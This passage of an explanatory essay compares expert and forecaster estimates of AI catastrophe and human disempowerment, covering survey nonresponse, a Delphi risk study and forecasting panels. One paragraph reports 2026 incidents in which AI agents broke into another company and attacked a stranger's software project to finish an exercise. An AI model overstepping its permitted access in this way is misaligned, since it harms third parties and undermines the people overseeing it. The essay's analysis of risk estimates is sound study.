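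Wording affected these answers too. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause it.

Only about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded to the survey, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. The share of all those invited who would give 5 percent or more could be anywhere from about 7 percent, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 93 percent, if all of them would. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the large number of responses does not remove the uncertainty about those who did not respond.

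A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher probabilities for a much milder outcome. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five still exceeded 10 percent.

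In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures, and a single severe hurricane can exceed it. The threshold for deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the tournament's. On average, respondents gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing such harm by 2030. An expert could consistently give that answer and also give extinction by 2030 almost no chance.

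The 24 figures can't be added together either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally serious. The study is useful for deciding which risks need attention soon, but it gives little evidence about whether AI could permanently overpower humanity.

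### Differences between fields and changes since 2022

In the first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, computer scientists' forecasts mostly did not differ from those of economists and policy researchers. They should have differed if knowledge of ML largely determined what people expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance alone.

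Individual experts differed far more than the groups did. A quarter of them predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least 50 percent of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted 10 percent or less. However, the panel's questions were about AI's progress and use, so the fields might still disagree about Carlsmith's later premises. Computer scientists and economists did differ when the panel later asked how much rapid AI progress would raise economic growth. Economists' disagreement about growth was mostly about AI's effects, as was the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

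Most of the studies that break down the disagreement are now old. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, its superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060, and gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but timelines were not the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates of risk. Raising their probability for Carlsmith's timelines premise from 80 to 100 percent would increase the product of their six medians only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent.

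The incidents of 2026 could matter more, because they are the kind of evidence the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project to complete an exercise. These incidents make it seem more likely that deployed systems will seek access and influence in unintended ways. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and people stopped the systems, so a sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate for unintended power-seeking and leave their estimate for disempowerment at 5 percent. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

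A new round of forecasts could not show whether ML researchers judge disempowerment better than superforecasters do, because there is no outcome to compare their answers with. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030, which will show whose short-range forecasts were better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy on those questions should count in judging the same people's forecasts about 2100.
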